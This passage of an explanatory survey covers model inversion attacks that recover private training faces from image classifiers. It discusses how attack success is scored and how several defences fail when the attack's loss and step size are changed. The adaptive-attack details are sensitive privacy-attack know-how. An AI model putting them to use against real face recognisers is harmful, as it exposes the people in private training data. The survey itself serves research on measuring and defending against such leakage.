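The copy inherits the target's mistakes and adds its own. More samples help only up to a point. With 90,000 samples, the first copy's distance from the private data fell to 4.44, still well above the target's own 3.40. Real photographs helped more, as an attacker with 50,000 samples and 30% of the private training set reached 3.78.

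Copying also complicates membership inference. A copy is trained on the target's samples, so a test on the copy may correctly identify an image as training data even though no private dataset ever contained it. *MGI* (2026) therefore treats distinguishing a model's real training images from generated ones as a separate problem, including when one model's samples become the next model's training data.

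### When rare kinds disappear

To see what the copy got wrong, Hu and Pang sorted the celebrity photographs into 30 groups by visual features and measured each group's share of the private data, the target's samples, and the copy's samples. Large groups tended to grow from each set to the next, while small groups shrank. For example, if a group made up 2% of the private data and each generator reduced its share by a quarter, the target would produce it 1.5% of the time and the copy about 1.1%.

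Teo and colleagues found the opposite, as their GANs' output was more balanced than the training data. An attacker who has only samples therefore can't tell which way to adjust an estimate.

The problem is worst when the attacker wants to know whether the training set contains a rare kind of example, such as X-rays showing a particular disease. Suppose one X-ray in 10,000 shows it. A faithful generator would produce none in 20,000 samples about 13.5% of the time, since $(1 - 0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 0.135$, but the attacker could find one by drawing more. If the generator has dropped the disease altogether, no number of samples will reveal it.

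A positive result can also mislead. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of healthy X-rays would flag about 200 of the 20,000, but only about two of those flagged would show the disease.

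## How to tell whether an attack recovered anything private

Attack accuracy has a similar weakness because it also depends on a classifier, the evaluator. If the evaluator accepts faces that look nothing like employee 412, they count as successes even though the attack didn't recover that person's appearance.

### The usual measures

Researchers normally train the evaluator on the same private photographs as the target, but with a different architecture. The target's own scores can't be used to judge the attack, because the search has already raised them. The evaluator plays no part in the search, so images that score well only because of quirks in the target shouldn't score well on the evaluator. Peng and colleagues call attack accuracy an "automated proxy for human evaluation".

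The evaluator is a good proxy on ordinary photographs. The evaluators that Smith and colleagues trained identified the right person in 96.9% of held-out FaceScrub photographs and 91.2% of those from CelebA. But an attack doesn't produce ordinary photographs. Wen and colleagues used the pixel search to make images that resemble random noise, and their evaluator assigned each one a probability above 0.9 for the intended class. They show examples but don't report how often this happens. It may be uncommon, since Zhang and colleagues' evaluator had rejected every image from the pixel search.

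Most papers also report a feature distance. The researcher passes the reconstruction and the private photographs through a network, takes the list of numbers it computes for each image just before the class scores, and measures how far apart the lists are. Fang and colleagues describe two versions, one that measures the distance to the average of the person's photographs and one that measures the distance to the nearest photograph. The two distances can differ. If two photographs of employee 412 sit at 0 and 10 on a line, a reconstruction at 5 matches their average exactly but is 5 away from either photograph. Peng and colleagues compute the distance with a separately trained face recogniser, FaceNet, for high-resolution images, but with the evaluator itself for low-resolution ones, where the evaluator's mistakes may also affect the distance.

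The Fréchet inception distance measures realism, and it can be misleading about privacy. Wen and colleagues tested one attack that produced recognisable faces but scored 358, and another that scored better, at 235, although some of its images were too poor to show much of a face. Another measure is the accuracy, on real photographs, of a new classifier trained on the reconstructions. This can also be misleading, because Wen and colleagues found a set of generated images that trained an accurate classifier but looked nothing like the private data.

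### Replacing the evaluator with a multimodal model

In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025, since revised), Ho, Koh and colleagues scored reconstructions with Gemini 2.0, a Google model that accepts images and text. They gave it each reconstruction with four real photographs of the person and asked whether the reconstruction and the photographs showed the same individual. The prompt told it to allow for differences in age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses. A "yes" counted as a success.

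In a check on real FaceScrub photographs, the judge answered "yes" for 93.84% of pairs that showed the same person and 4.41% of pairs that didn't. On CelebA the figures were 94.88% and 8.25%. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer more than three quarters of the questions until the wording about identity was removed.

They then re-scored 27 set-ups, 23 with ordinary target models and four with defended ones. The table gives a selection.

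| Attack | Target and private data | Generator's training data | Usual evaluator | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| Plug & Play | MaxViT, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 79.48% | 30.19% |
| IF-GMI | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IF-GMI | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | MetFaces (art) | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| PLG-MI | VGG16, CelebA | CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% |
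| PLG-MI | VGG16, CelebA | FFHQ | 88.67% | 48.47% |
| KED-MI | VGG16, CelebA | CelebA | 73.13% | 69.53% |
| Plug & Play | ResNeSt-101, dog breeds | Dogs | 81.98% | 74.58% |

No set-up reached 80% according to the judge, and the highest score was 79.93%, for an attack called LOMMA that maximises the logit and uses extra models in the search. This set-up averaged 80.73% when Ho and colleagues repeated the scoring three times, so 80% is not a meaningful cutoff. The drop varied widely between set-ups and was generally smaller when the generator's public data came from the same collection as the private data.

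When IF-GMI used a generator trained on art, its search probably found images that satisfied classifiers without resembling the people. In Ho and colleagues' run, the judge accepted 1.56% of those faces, fewer than the 4.41% of mismatched photographs it accepted by mistake. It may have rejected some of the faces for their painted style, which the prompt didn't tell it to ignore. Qiu and colleagues' earlier finding that IF-GMI lost only three points with a generator trained on art is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that searching inside the generator reaches faces that Plug & Play can't.

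### What the evaluator's approval is worth

In the first row of the table, the judge accepted 28.37% of the reconstructions and rejected 71.63%. The usual evaluator accepted 94.58% of those the judge accepted and 90.09% of those it rejected. Its overall score is therefore

$$0.2837 \times 0.9458 + 0.7163 \times 0.9009 \approx 0.268 + 0.645 \approx 0.91.$$

If the judge is right, only about 29% of the reconstructions the evaluator approved are real successes (0.268 out of 0.91). A reconstruction picked at random has a 28% chance of being one, so the evaluator's approval is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is a real success.

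An evaluator's approval can tell us little about whether an individual reconstruction succeeded, even when its overall success rate is close to the judge's. For KED-MI, the evaluator counted 73% of reconstructions as successes and the judge counted 70%. But the evaluator accepted 75% of the judge's successes and 70% of its failures, so the evaluator's approval raises the chance that the judge also counts a reconstruction as a success only from 70% to 71%.

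The errors also affect comparisons between models and between defences. MaxViT was 12 points harder to invert than ResNet-18 when scored by the evaluator, but about two points easier when scored by the judge. By the evaluator's scores, a defence that trains only the later layers on private data did better than one that removes some of the network's skip connections, at 34% against 43%. By the judge's scores it did worse, at 25% against 18%.

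### Why failures pass a second classifier

Ho and colleagues explain the false successes as a kind of adversarial example, an input that makes a network give an answer people would reject. The familiar kind changes a photograph imperceptibly and the network's answer changes. Here the image looks like somebody else and the network still gives the same answer. In symbols, a reconstruction $x^r$ of person $y$ is a false success when

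$$T(x^r) = y \quad \text{but} \quad f_{\text{oracle}}(x^r) \neq y,$$

where $T$ is the target and $f_{\text{oracle}}$ is an ideal observer. Any failed reconstruction that the target accepts meets this definition, so the equation doesn't explain why a separate evaluator should make the same mistake.

Their explanation is that adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Two networks trained on the same data for the same task tend to learn similar patterns, including ones that people can't see, so an image that exploits such patterns in the target may also fool the evaluator. To test this, they ran the usual evaluator on the Plug & Play reconstructions that had failed, and it assigned 89.04% of them to the intended person. For comparison, they gave each of the same number of FFHQ photographs the name of a random person from FaceScrub. The evaluator assigned 0.94% of these photographs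 to the person named. With MaxViT as the evaluator, the figures were 73.95% and 0.22%.

Failed reconstructions carry information specific to the intended person, because random faces do not pass the evaluator. That information may still be visible. The evaluator has to choose one of 530 people, so it can correctly choose employee 412 for a face that has her hair, skin colour and jaw but is plainly a different woman. The judge would reject the same face. Photographs of people who resemble her would have been a harder control than random strangers. This matters for privacy because a face that isn't recognisable as a person can still reveal that person's sex or hair colour, as Zhang and colleagues' tests on individual traits showed.

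### How far to trust the judge

The judge is less reliable on reconstructions than on photographs. Ho and colleagues had four people assess each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. The judge accepted 95.16% of the reconstructions that people accepted, but also 22.88% of those that people rejected. The second figure is about five times its error rate on real FaceScrub photographs. The test leaves out the most doubtful images, on which people disagreed.

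If the judge is too lenient, even 28.37% may be too high. The correction that Teo and colleagues used to count women among generated faces also works here:

$$p = \frac{0.2837 - 0.2288}{0.9516 - 0.2288} \approx 0.08.$$

The true rate would then be about 8%, or 27% with the error rates from real photographs. The best score, 79.93%, hardly changes, because few failures are left for the judge to accept by mistake. The correction is rough because the judge's error rate differs between set-ups. For example, it can't have wrongly accepted 23% of the art-based faces, since it accepted under 2% of them in total.

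In another comparison with people's judgements, Ho and colleagues give false-positive rates of 15.13% for the judge and 43.70% for the usual evaluator. The evaluator is still much worse, but its rate is about half the 90.09% it got in the first set-up, where the judge's answers served as the truth, so the exact size of its error is uncertain. The judge's answers are stable, though. A newer version, Gemini 2.5, gave 29.08% on the first set-up, and rewording the question moved the result by about three points.

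Reconstructions can convince human judges. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to name the person in a photograph. They then inverted these models with a StyleGAN generator. Paid online workers compared the reconstructions with the private photographs and accepted 61.21% of them as matches.

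Another option is to use a face recogniser to check whether two pictures match, instead of having it pick the closest person from a list. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) does this for faces recovered from stolen embeddings. It counts a reconstruction as a success when the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the real photograph exceeds a threshold, 0.1051 for one recogniser and 0.1111 for another. The recogniser used for checking is never the one under attack. A face that resembles employee 412 more than anyone else on the list can fail this test. The test might still produce false matches because of patterns that face recognisers share.

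### When the usual evaluator counts too few successes

The errors described so far make attacks look too successful. Smith and colleagues (October 2026) found a case in which the usual evaluator probably makes attacks look too weak. They trained a second evaluator by adversarial training. At each step, this method slightly alters every photograph in the way that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered version. The network learns to rely less on non-robust features, which such changes easily disturb, and more on robust ones, which people can usually see.

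Both evaluators scored the same reconstructions, so any difference comes from the scoring. The table shows Plug & Play attacks on six ResNet-152 targets, four of which were themselves adversarially trained. The last column gives the FaceNet feature distance, where lower means closer to the private photographs.

| Private data | Target's training | Usual evaluator | Robust evaluator | Feature distance |
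|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | Ordinary | 0.823 | 0.463 | 0.806 |
| FaceScrub | Adversarial, weaker | 0.676 | 0.934 | 0.758 |
| FaceScrub | Adversarial, stronger | 0.430 | 0.901 | 0.849 |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 0.459 | 0.518 | 0.852 |
| CelebA | Adversarial, weaker | 0.415 | 0.713 | 0.822 |
| CelebA | Adversarial, stronger | 0.266 | 0.734 | 0.887 |

The robust evaluator correctly identified 93.3% of real FaceScrub photographs and 83.4% of real CelebA photographs, slightly worse than the usual evaluator on both. Yet it accepted more than twice as many reconstructions from the strongly trained targets as the usual one did, so better face recognition alone doesn't explain the difference.

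Both kinds of error can occur because a reconstruction may contain visible features, hidden ones or both. Suppose an evaluator identifies a reconstruction as employee 412 if its visible and hidden features score at least 4 points in total. A reconstruction from an ordinary target scores 1 for visible features and 4 for hidden ones, so it passes with 5, although people wouldn't recognise her in it. One from a robust target scores 3 for visible features and 0 for hidden ones, so it fails, although it looks more like her. A robust evaluator that ignores hidden features and counts visible ones double would give the first reconstruction 2 points and the second 6, so only the second would pass.

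On this account, the usual evaluator overstates leakage from ordinary models, as Ho and colleagues describe, and understates it for models that rely on robust features. The FaceScrub results fit both claims. On CelebA, the ordinary target's score rose slightly under the robust evaluator, so Smith and colleagues' test gives no sign that the usual evaluator overstates leakage there.

The feature distances support part of this. On both datasets, reconstructions from the weakly trained targets were closer to the private photographs than those from the ordinary targets, although the weakly trained targets ranked as safer under the usual evaluator. Reconstructions from the strongly trained targets were slightly farther away than those from the ordinary targets, which doesn't fit the robust evaluator's estimate that the strongly trained FaceScrub model leaks about twice as much as the ordinary one.

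Another reason to doubt the 0.901 is that the robust evaluator and the robust target learned from the same people by the same method, so their features may match unusually well. This is the transfer problem again, now between robust networks. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as the truth and use the gap between them to measure how much the result depends on the choice of evaluator. They did not ask people or a multimodal judge to assess these images, which would be the natural way to settle the question.

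### Measuring the recovery of individual photographs

Even a perfect judge of identity would measure only how well an attack reconstructs a class. When the class is a disease, this shows little about privacy, because a typical X-ray of a known disease is public knowledge. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, therefore ask how well an attack recovers each training image.

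In one example, a private set contains five images. One attack recovers all five, while another recovers only one and repeats it. Both have perfect accuracy and a feature distance of zero. The Fréchet inception distance would penalise the lack of variety, but it also penalises harmless duplicates. An attack that recovers four images once each gets a better score than one that recovers the same four and repeats some, although both reveal the same information.

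Their score, called DDCS, starts from the private images:

1. For each reconstruction, find the nearest private image and record the distance under that image.
2. For each private image, take the smallest recorded distance $d_i$. (Another version takes the average.)
3. Give the image a score of $1/(d_i + c)$, where the constant $c$ stops the score from growing without limit. An image with no recorded distance scores 0.
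4. Average the scores over all the private images.

Suppose there are four private photographs and three reconstructions. Two reconstructions are nearest to the first photograph, at distances of 0.2 and 0.6, and the other is nearest to the third photograph, at 0.5. With $c = 1$, the photographs score 0.83, 0, 0.67 and 0, so the attack scores their average, 0.375. Repeating the best reconstruction a hundred times would not change the score, but adding a reconstruction close to the second photograph would raise it.

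Li, Bai and colleagues attacked a VGG16 trained on 50,981 photographs of 1,000 people. Plug & Play had an attack accuracy of 97.67%, but its coverage, the share of private photographs that the reconstructions represent, was only 32%. They then added faces from a second generator, tuned using the target. Accuracy stayed at 97.67%, while coverage rose to 39% and DDCS from 0.52 to 0.71. They found that most private photographs had no match, and that these usually had more complex features.

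A match in this sense doesn't prove that the attack recovered a photograph, because every reconstruction has a nearest private image, however far away it is. Wen and colleagues' version of coverage counts the private images that are nearest to some reconstruction of the same class, so it can be high even when the reconstructions are poor. For a target trained on 1,000 photographs, the pixel search covered 100% of them, although its output was close to noise. There was apparently only one photograph per person, so each was automatically the nearest in its class. With 20,000 photographs, the pixel search covered 10% and PLG-MI 14%.

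DDCS does better because it includes the distance, but a convincing new picture of employee 412 could still be fairly close to one of her photographs by chance. A stricter test would check whether the reconstructions are closer to her training photographs than to other photographs of her that the company never used. If they aren't, the attack has recovered her appearance but nothing specific to the training photographs. Membership tests for generators rely on the same comparison.

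Wen and colleagues trained target models on sets of 1,000 to 20,000 photographs, each including the same 1,000 pictures. For each shared picture, they asked GPT-4o which set gave the most similar reconstruction. With PLG-MI, it chose the smallest set 28% of the time and the largest 8%, compared with 17% for random guessing. The Fréchet inception distance, however, improved from 128 to 85 as the sets grew. A larger training set seems to help an attack produce typical faces while making any one photograph harder to recover.

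They also planted a detail not found in ordinary faces. Some of the target's training photographs had a black square, 16 pixels wide, in the bottom right corner. Zhang and colleagues' attack reproduced the square clearly, and so did DeepInversion, an attack that uses statistics stored in the target's weights. An attack that trains a network to turn class scores back into pictures never reproduced it, even though the attacker's own data included pictures with the square. Planting a mark like this can test whether an attack uses information from the target, provided the attacker's generator hasn't learned the mark from its own training data. Because many photographs shared the square, reproducing it shows only that an attack can recover a pattern from the training set, not an individual photograph.

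## Defences and what happens when the attack adapts to them

An owner could protect a classifier completely by training it to give the same scores for every photograph, but then it could not recognise anyone. Practical defences try to lower attack accuracy without losing much test accuracy, which is the share of new photographs that the classifier identifies correctly.

The simplest defences change only the model's outputs, for example by rounding the scores or adding noise to them. They do nothing against an attacker who has the weights, and it isn't clear how much they help against one who doesn't. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*, consider black-box attacks relatively easy to defend against. But Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, tested rounding and noise against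 two black-box attacks on neural networks and found that neither helped, however coarse the rounding or strong the noise. The remaining defences change how the owner trains the model.

### Penalising dependence on the photograph

Wang and colleagues reasoned that inversion works because the model's predictions depend on its inputs. Their defence, MID, adds a penalty on that dependence to the training loss:

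$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(y, f(x))\right] + \lambda\, I(X; \hat{Y}), \qquad I(X; \hat{Y}) = H(\hat{Y}) - H(\hat{Y} \mid X).$$

$I(X; \hat{Y})$ is the mutual information between photograph and prediction, which measures how much the prediction reveals about the photograph. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises this information. $H$ is entropy, or unpredictability. $H(\hat{Y})$ is high when scores vary widely between photographs, and $H(\hat{Y} \mid X)$ is high when the model adds randomness, so the same photograph gets different scores each time. The penalty therefore favours scores that are similar across photographs but noisy for each one.

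Computing the mutual information exactly would take the joint distribution of photographs and scores, which nobody has. So the network turns each photograph into a random code at an inner layer and computes the scores from the code alone. The scores can't contain more information about the photograph than the code does, so it is enough to limit the code. *Rank Matters* (2024) gives the resulting penalty, which for each number in the code is

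$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \log \sigma^2 - \mu^2 - \sigma^2\right).$$

A VAE's training loss includes the same penalty on its latent codes. If a number in the code has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 for every photograph, it carries no information about the photograph and its penalty is zero. If it has a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5 for a particular photograph, the penalty is about 2.3. Training keeps such a number only if it helps identify the person enough to outweigh the penalty.

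Peng and colleagues objected that this penalty works directly against training, since a classifier has to link photographs to names. Their own defence, BiDO, penalises dependence on the photograph but rewards dependence on the label:

$$\tilde{L} = L + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left[\lambda_x\, d(X, Z_j) - \lambda_y\, d(Y, Z_j)\right].$$

Here $Z_j$ is the output of the $j$-th inner layer, $Y$ is the correct label and $d$ is a measure of dependence. The better of the two measures they tried is called HSIC, which they estimate from a batch of $N$ photographs as

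$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z_j) = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(K H L H).$$

The matrix $K$ contains the similarity between each pair of photographs, $L$ contains the similarity between the layer's outputs for each pair, and $H$ subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when photographs that look alike also produce similar outputs. Suppose a batch has two photographs, each with a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to the other. HSIC is 1 if the layer's outputs have the same similarities, and 0 if the layer gives both photographs identical outputs.

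Without its reward for keeping label information, the HSIC version of BiDO identified only 0.8% of test photographs. With the reward, BiDO did better than MID on a VGG16 trained on CelebA. The undefended model had a test accuracy of 86%, and KED-MI, the attack whose discriminator learns from the target, inverted it with 76% accuracy. BiDO lowered test accuracy to 80% and attack accuracy to 47%, while MID lowered them to 79% and 70%. A stronger MID penalty reduced attack accuracy to 33%, but the model then identified only 54% of test photographs.

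### Keeping private data out of the early layers

Face recognisers usually start from a network that someone else trained on a large public dataset. The owner then continues training on the private photographs, which normally changes every layer. In *Model Inversion Robustness*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2024) propose a defence, TL-DMI, that changes only the later layers. The early layers keep their weights from public training, so those weights contain nothing from the private photographs. The training loss doesn't change, and the owner only has to choose how many layers to freeze.

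They chose the early layers after measuring Fisher information, which indicates how sharply a loss responds to changes in a weight. They computed it for two losses, the classification loss and the distance between KED-MI's reconstructions and the private photographs. The early layers mattered most for the reconstructions and the last layers for classification. This fits earlier findings that early layers detect general features such as edges and patches of colour, which are similar in any set of pictures.

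On a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, TL-DMI lowered Plug & Play's attack accuracy from 88% to 22% and test accuracy from 94% to 91%. BiDO lowered test accuracy by about the same amount but lowered attack accuracy only to 77%. On a VGG16 trained on CelebA, TL-DMI lowered KED-MI's attack accuracy from 91% to 52% and test accuracy from 89% to 83%. On a dog-breed classifier, TL-DMI raised test accuracy from 75% to 80% and lowered attack accuracy from 92% to 61%. Freezing too many layers, however, sharply lowers test accuracy.

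Less accurate models are usually harder to invert, so a defence can look good only because it damages the model. Ho and colleagues checked for this by saving models at many stages of training and comparing those with equal test accuracy. For ResNet-18 models with about 91% test accuracy, attack accuracy was 92% when all 11.7 million weights were trained on private data and 22% when 8.9 million were. Lower test accuracy therefore can't explain the protection here.

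It is less clear that TL-DMI works by storing less private information. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* measured HSIC between the photographs and the first inner layer it examined in several ResNet-152 models. HSIC was 71.7 for both the undefended model and TL-DMI, and 73.7 for BiDO, which is supposed to reduce it. The researchers then retuned BiDO until HSIC fell to 2.2, but attack accuracy rose from 78% to 82%, closer to the undefended model's 88%. They suggest instead that successful defences shift a model towards non-robust features, which help it classify but are invisible to people.

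### Disrupting the attacker's search

Other defences try to make the search for a latent vector fail. The simplest is negative label smoothing, which changes the scores the model learns to produce. The usual target for a photograph of the first of three people is $y = (1, 0, 0)$. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, replace it with

$$y^{\text{LS}} = (1 - \alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{C},$$

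where $C$ is the number of classes. Ordinary label smoothing uses a positive $\alpha$ to make a model less certain, and with $\alpha = 0.3$ the target becomes $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$. With $\alpha = -0.3$ it becomes $(1.2, -0.1, -0.1)$. No set of probabilities can match a target above 1, so the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain, and training pushes the scores further and further apart.

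Struppek and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy dataset of two-dimensional points in three classes. The attack starts from a point in one class and moves it until the model assigns it to another class with more than 95% confidence. On an ordinary model this took 763 steps and ended at a distance of 3.23 from the nearest training point. With positive smoothing it took 3,113 steps but ended 0.65 away, because the model was confident only near its training data. With negative smoothing the model was confident almost everywhere, so the search stopped after 53 steps, just past the boundary and far from any training point.

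The face recognition models used negative label smoothing, with none in the first rounds of training and then a gradual shift to $\alpha = -0.05$. On a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, this cut the accuracy of the Plug & Play attack from 94% to 14%, and the model's test accuracy from 95% to 91.5%. Ordinary positive smoothing made a similar model trained on CelebA easier to invert, raising attack accuracy from 82% to 93%. With negative smoothing, the faces the attack chose as starting points resembled the intended person less, and its gradient often changed direction from one step to the next, sometimes reversing.

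RoLSS, which Koh and colleagues published in 2024, weakens the gradient by changing the network's structure. In many networks, a skip connection carries a block's input $x$ around the block and adds it to the block's result $F(x)$, so the output is $x + F(x)$. It also gives the gradient a direct path back. If $F$ has a slope of 0.1, the slope through the block is 1.1 with the connection and 0.1 without it. RoLSS removes the skip connection in the last stage of the network, and a variant, RoLSS-SSF, only reduces its contribution.

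In Trap-MID (Liu and Chen, 2024), the model's owner trains it to assign any picture containing a certain trigger pattern to a certain person, with a different pattern for each person. An attacker's search that finds a person's pattern gets a high score without having to recover that person's face.

MIDRE, by Tran and colleagues (2025), erases a random part of each private photograph during training, so the model rarely receives a whole face. The features it learns should then match poorly with the complete faces a generator produces. Smith and colleagues found that MIDRE lowered test accuracy only from 94.3% to 94.1% on FaceScrub, but by nine percentage points on CelebA.

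### Why differential privacy need not hide a class

Differential privacy limits what the model learns from any single record. Suppose the company has 30 photographs of employee 412. A differentially private model trained on 29 of them must behave much like one trained on all 30, but both can learn her face. The guarantee is weaker for larger groups of records, because removing $k$ records can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, removing all 30 of her photographs can change it by a factor of up to about 20.

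The company could instead treat all 30 photographs as a single record. A small $\varepsilon$ would then hide her face, but the model would have to behave almost as if it had never seen her, so it couldn't recognise her.

Wang and colleagues derived a similar limit for the whole training set. They compare a model trained on real data with one trained on data in which the private features have no connection to the labels, which therefore can't teach a model anything useful to an attacker. An attacker's advantage from the real model is at most as large as anyone's ability to tell the two models apart. The two training sets can differ in all $n$ records, so for the simplest form of differential privacy the bound is

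$$\text{advantage} \leq \frac{e^{n\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{n\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

With 30,000 photographs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the right-hand side is practically 1, so the bound rules out nothing. To hold the advantage to 5 percentage points, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.000003, and a model trained with that much noise would learn nothing useful. Wang and colleagues conclude that differential privacy can't stop inversion of a useful model. But the theorem shows only that differential privacy doesn't guarantee protection, because an attack can still fail when the bound is near 1.

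Zhang and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits, because they found it hard to train a useful face recogniser with differential privacy. Their target was a small network trained on the digits 0 to 4, with the digits 5 to 9 as public data. They trained it without noise and with enough noise for $\varepsilon$ to be about 10, 5, 1 and 0.1. The attacker was given each private image with its centre masked and had to restore the missing part. At every level of noise, the attack was more accurate than a generator that filled the gap without using the target. More noise didn't reliably help, and the attack sometimes did better at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ than at $\varepsilon = 1$. They suggest that limiting what the model learns from each image may push it towards features shared by a whole class.

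This is an easy test for an attacker. Digits are simple, there are only five classes, and the visible edge of the image already reveals part of the shape. Each class also has thousands of images, so hiding any one of them still leaves enough to learn what a 3 looks like, which isn't private information. A class with 30 photographs of one person is harder to attack and matters more to the owner.

Wang and colleagues later trained two models on faces from CelebA, one with differential privacy (81.4% test accuracy) and one with MID (80.8%). Reconstructions from the differentially private model kept many of the person's facial features, while those from the MID model looked almost completely different from the person. This extends the result beyond digits, but the differentially private model was accurate enough that its guarantee was probably weak, so the test doesn't show what happens to faces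 when $\varepsilon$ is small. The attacks they tested also did about as well on data the models had not been trained on as on the training data. We would expect this if inversion recovers what a class has in common, because differential privacy is designed to protect single records, not to hide shared features.

### Changing the loss and the step size

Most of these defences had faced attacks with fixed settings. Smith and colleagues (October 2026) kept the same defended models and generator and changed only the search. They replaced Plug & Play's Poincaré loss with either ordinary cross-entropy or a negatively smoothed version of it, an idea they borrowed from negative label smoothing. The smoothed version also made undefended models easier to invert. Smith and colleagues also raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, from 0.005 to 0.05.

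The table shows their results for ResNet-152 models. The adapted figure is the highest accuracy reached by the standard attack or either of the two new versions.

| Defence | FaceScrub: test accuracy | Standard attack | Adapted attack | CelebA: test accuracy | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 84.5% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 80.2% | 47.4% | 78.1% |
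| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 81.4% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 80.5% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% | 53.7% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 86.9% | 34.3% | 49.2% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 80.6% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% | 75.6% | 16.7% | 25.8% |

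On FaceScrub, the adapted attack recovered more from the Trap-MID model than the standard attack did from a model with no defence. The increases don't seem to come from invisible patterns that fool the evaluator. With an evaluator trained to rely on robust features, attack accuracy still rose from 7% to 48% for negative label smoothing, from 23% to 66% for Trap-MID and from 13% to 34% for TL-DMI. The reconstructions also moved closer to the private photographs in the feature space of a separate face recogniser.

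When Smith and colleagues plotted the gradients from the standard attack on the model trained with negative label smoothing, they could see the eyes, nose and mouth, although only 10.5% of the reconstructions had passed. The gradients pointed in useful directions, but the search did not move far enough along them.

Plug & Play's update rule, Adam, helps to explain why. Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, so the learning rate largely determines how far a latent number can move in a step. At a rate of 0.005, it can move by roughly 0.25 at most over the attack's 50 steps, compared with about 1 in the first 20 steps at 0.05. The extra range matters most when the starting faces are poor, as they are with negative label smoothing. Larger steps may also carry the search past small dips in the loss where it would otherwise get stuck. Because Adam rescales the gradient, shrinking it,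 as RoLSS does, shouldn't stop the search unless the defence also distorts the gradient's direction.

The loss matters because it supplies that direction. When a model has negative label smoothing, its confidence saturates very early, leaving ordinary cross-entropy with almost no slope and the negatively smoothed loss with a little. Against negative label smoothing on FaceScrub, larger steps with ordinary cross-entropy gave 47%, and the smoothed loss raised this to 69%. Against Trap-MID, the two losses did about equally well, at 85% and 87%. Against MIDRE, ordinary cross-entropy gave 42%, worse than the standard attack, while the smoothed loss gave 70%. If only ordinary cross-entropy had been tested, MIDRE would have appeared to withstand an adapted attack.

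It is less clear why the changes work on Trap-MID. Its gradients looked sparse and much less like a face, and only about 1% of their length lay along the generator's surface, less than we would expect for a random direction. Perhaps most of the gradient points towards the trigger pattern, which a face generator can't produce. The generator would then filter out this decoy part of the gradient, and the search would use the small part that remains.

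### What stays protected

The adapted attack also recovered more from the undefended model, so a fairer measure is how much of each defence's lead over that model remains. On FaceScrub, the lead shrank from 72 to 28 percentage points for negative label smoothing, from 42 to 10 for Trap-MID, and from 67 to 51 for TL-DMI. It hardly changed for RoLSS, from 35 to 34, but RoLSS lowers test accuracy by nearly six points.

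These leads depend heavily on the data and the network. On CelebA, attack accuracy stayed near 35% against negative label smoothing but rose to almost 70% against the undefended model. The adapted attack did better against MID than against the undefended model. The two RoLSS models leaked little on CelebA, but they identified only 54% and 43% of test photographs, so few people would want to use them. On another architecture, DenseNet-169, trained on FaceScrub, the adapted attack reached 67% accuracy against TL-DMI, and TL-DMI's lead fell from 60 points to 30.

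The one model that the changes barely affected was trained with AT-AT, a method that teaches a network to rely on non-robust features. Attack accuracy stayed at 5.8% on FaceScrub and rose only from 4.9% to 5.5% on CelebA. Test accuracy was 94.1% on FaceScrub and 81.9% on CelebA, close to the undefended models. But AT-AT is meant as an experiment, because tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a photograph make such a model fail. On FaceScrub, changing each pixel by at most one hundred-thousandth of its range cut the model's accuracy to 12%.

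Even the adapted figures probably understate what an attacker could recover. On FaceScrub, IF-GMI, which also searches inside the generator, reached 77% against MIDRE and 94% against BiDO with its standard settings, more than the adapted version of Plug & Play. The new losses and larger steps improved IF-GMI from 9% to 53% against negative label smoothing and helped slightly against the two RoLSS models, but they made it less effective against most others, including the undefended model. Smith and colleagues suggest that trying several increases in the learning rate, instead of only a tenfold one, might make IF-GMI more effective.

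### Testing a defence

Low attack accuracy may mean that the model reveals little about its classes, or that the search was badly tuned for that model. The same problem arose with adversarial examples, where many defences seemed to work until someone designed an attack for each one.

Researchers had already tested some of the defences against adapted attacks. Struppek and colleagues tried other losses, learning rates and starting points against negative label smoothing, but they missed its weakness because they did not try cross-entropy and larger steps together. Liu and Chen tested Trap-MID against attackers who knew about the trigger patterns, and Tran and colleagues tested MIDRE against attackers who knew which parts of the photographs the owner had erased. Smith and colleagues' attacker has no such knowledge of the defence and only searches differently.

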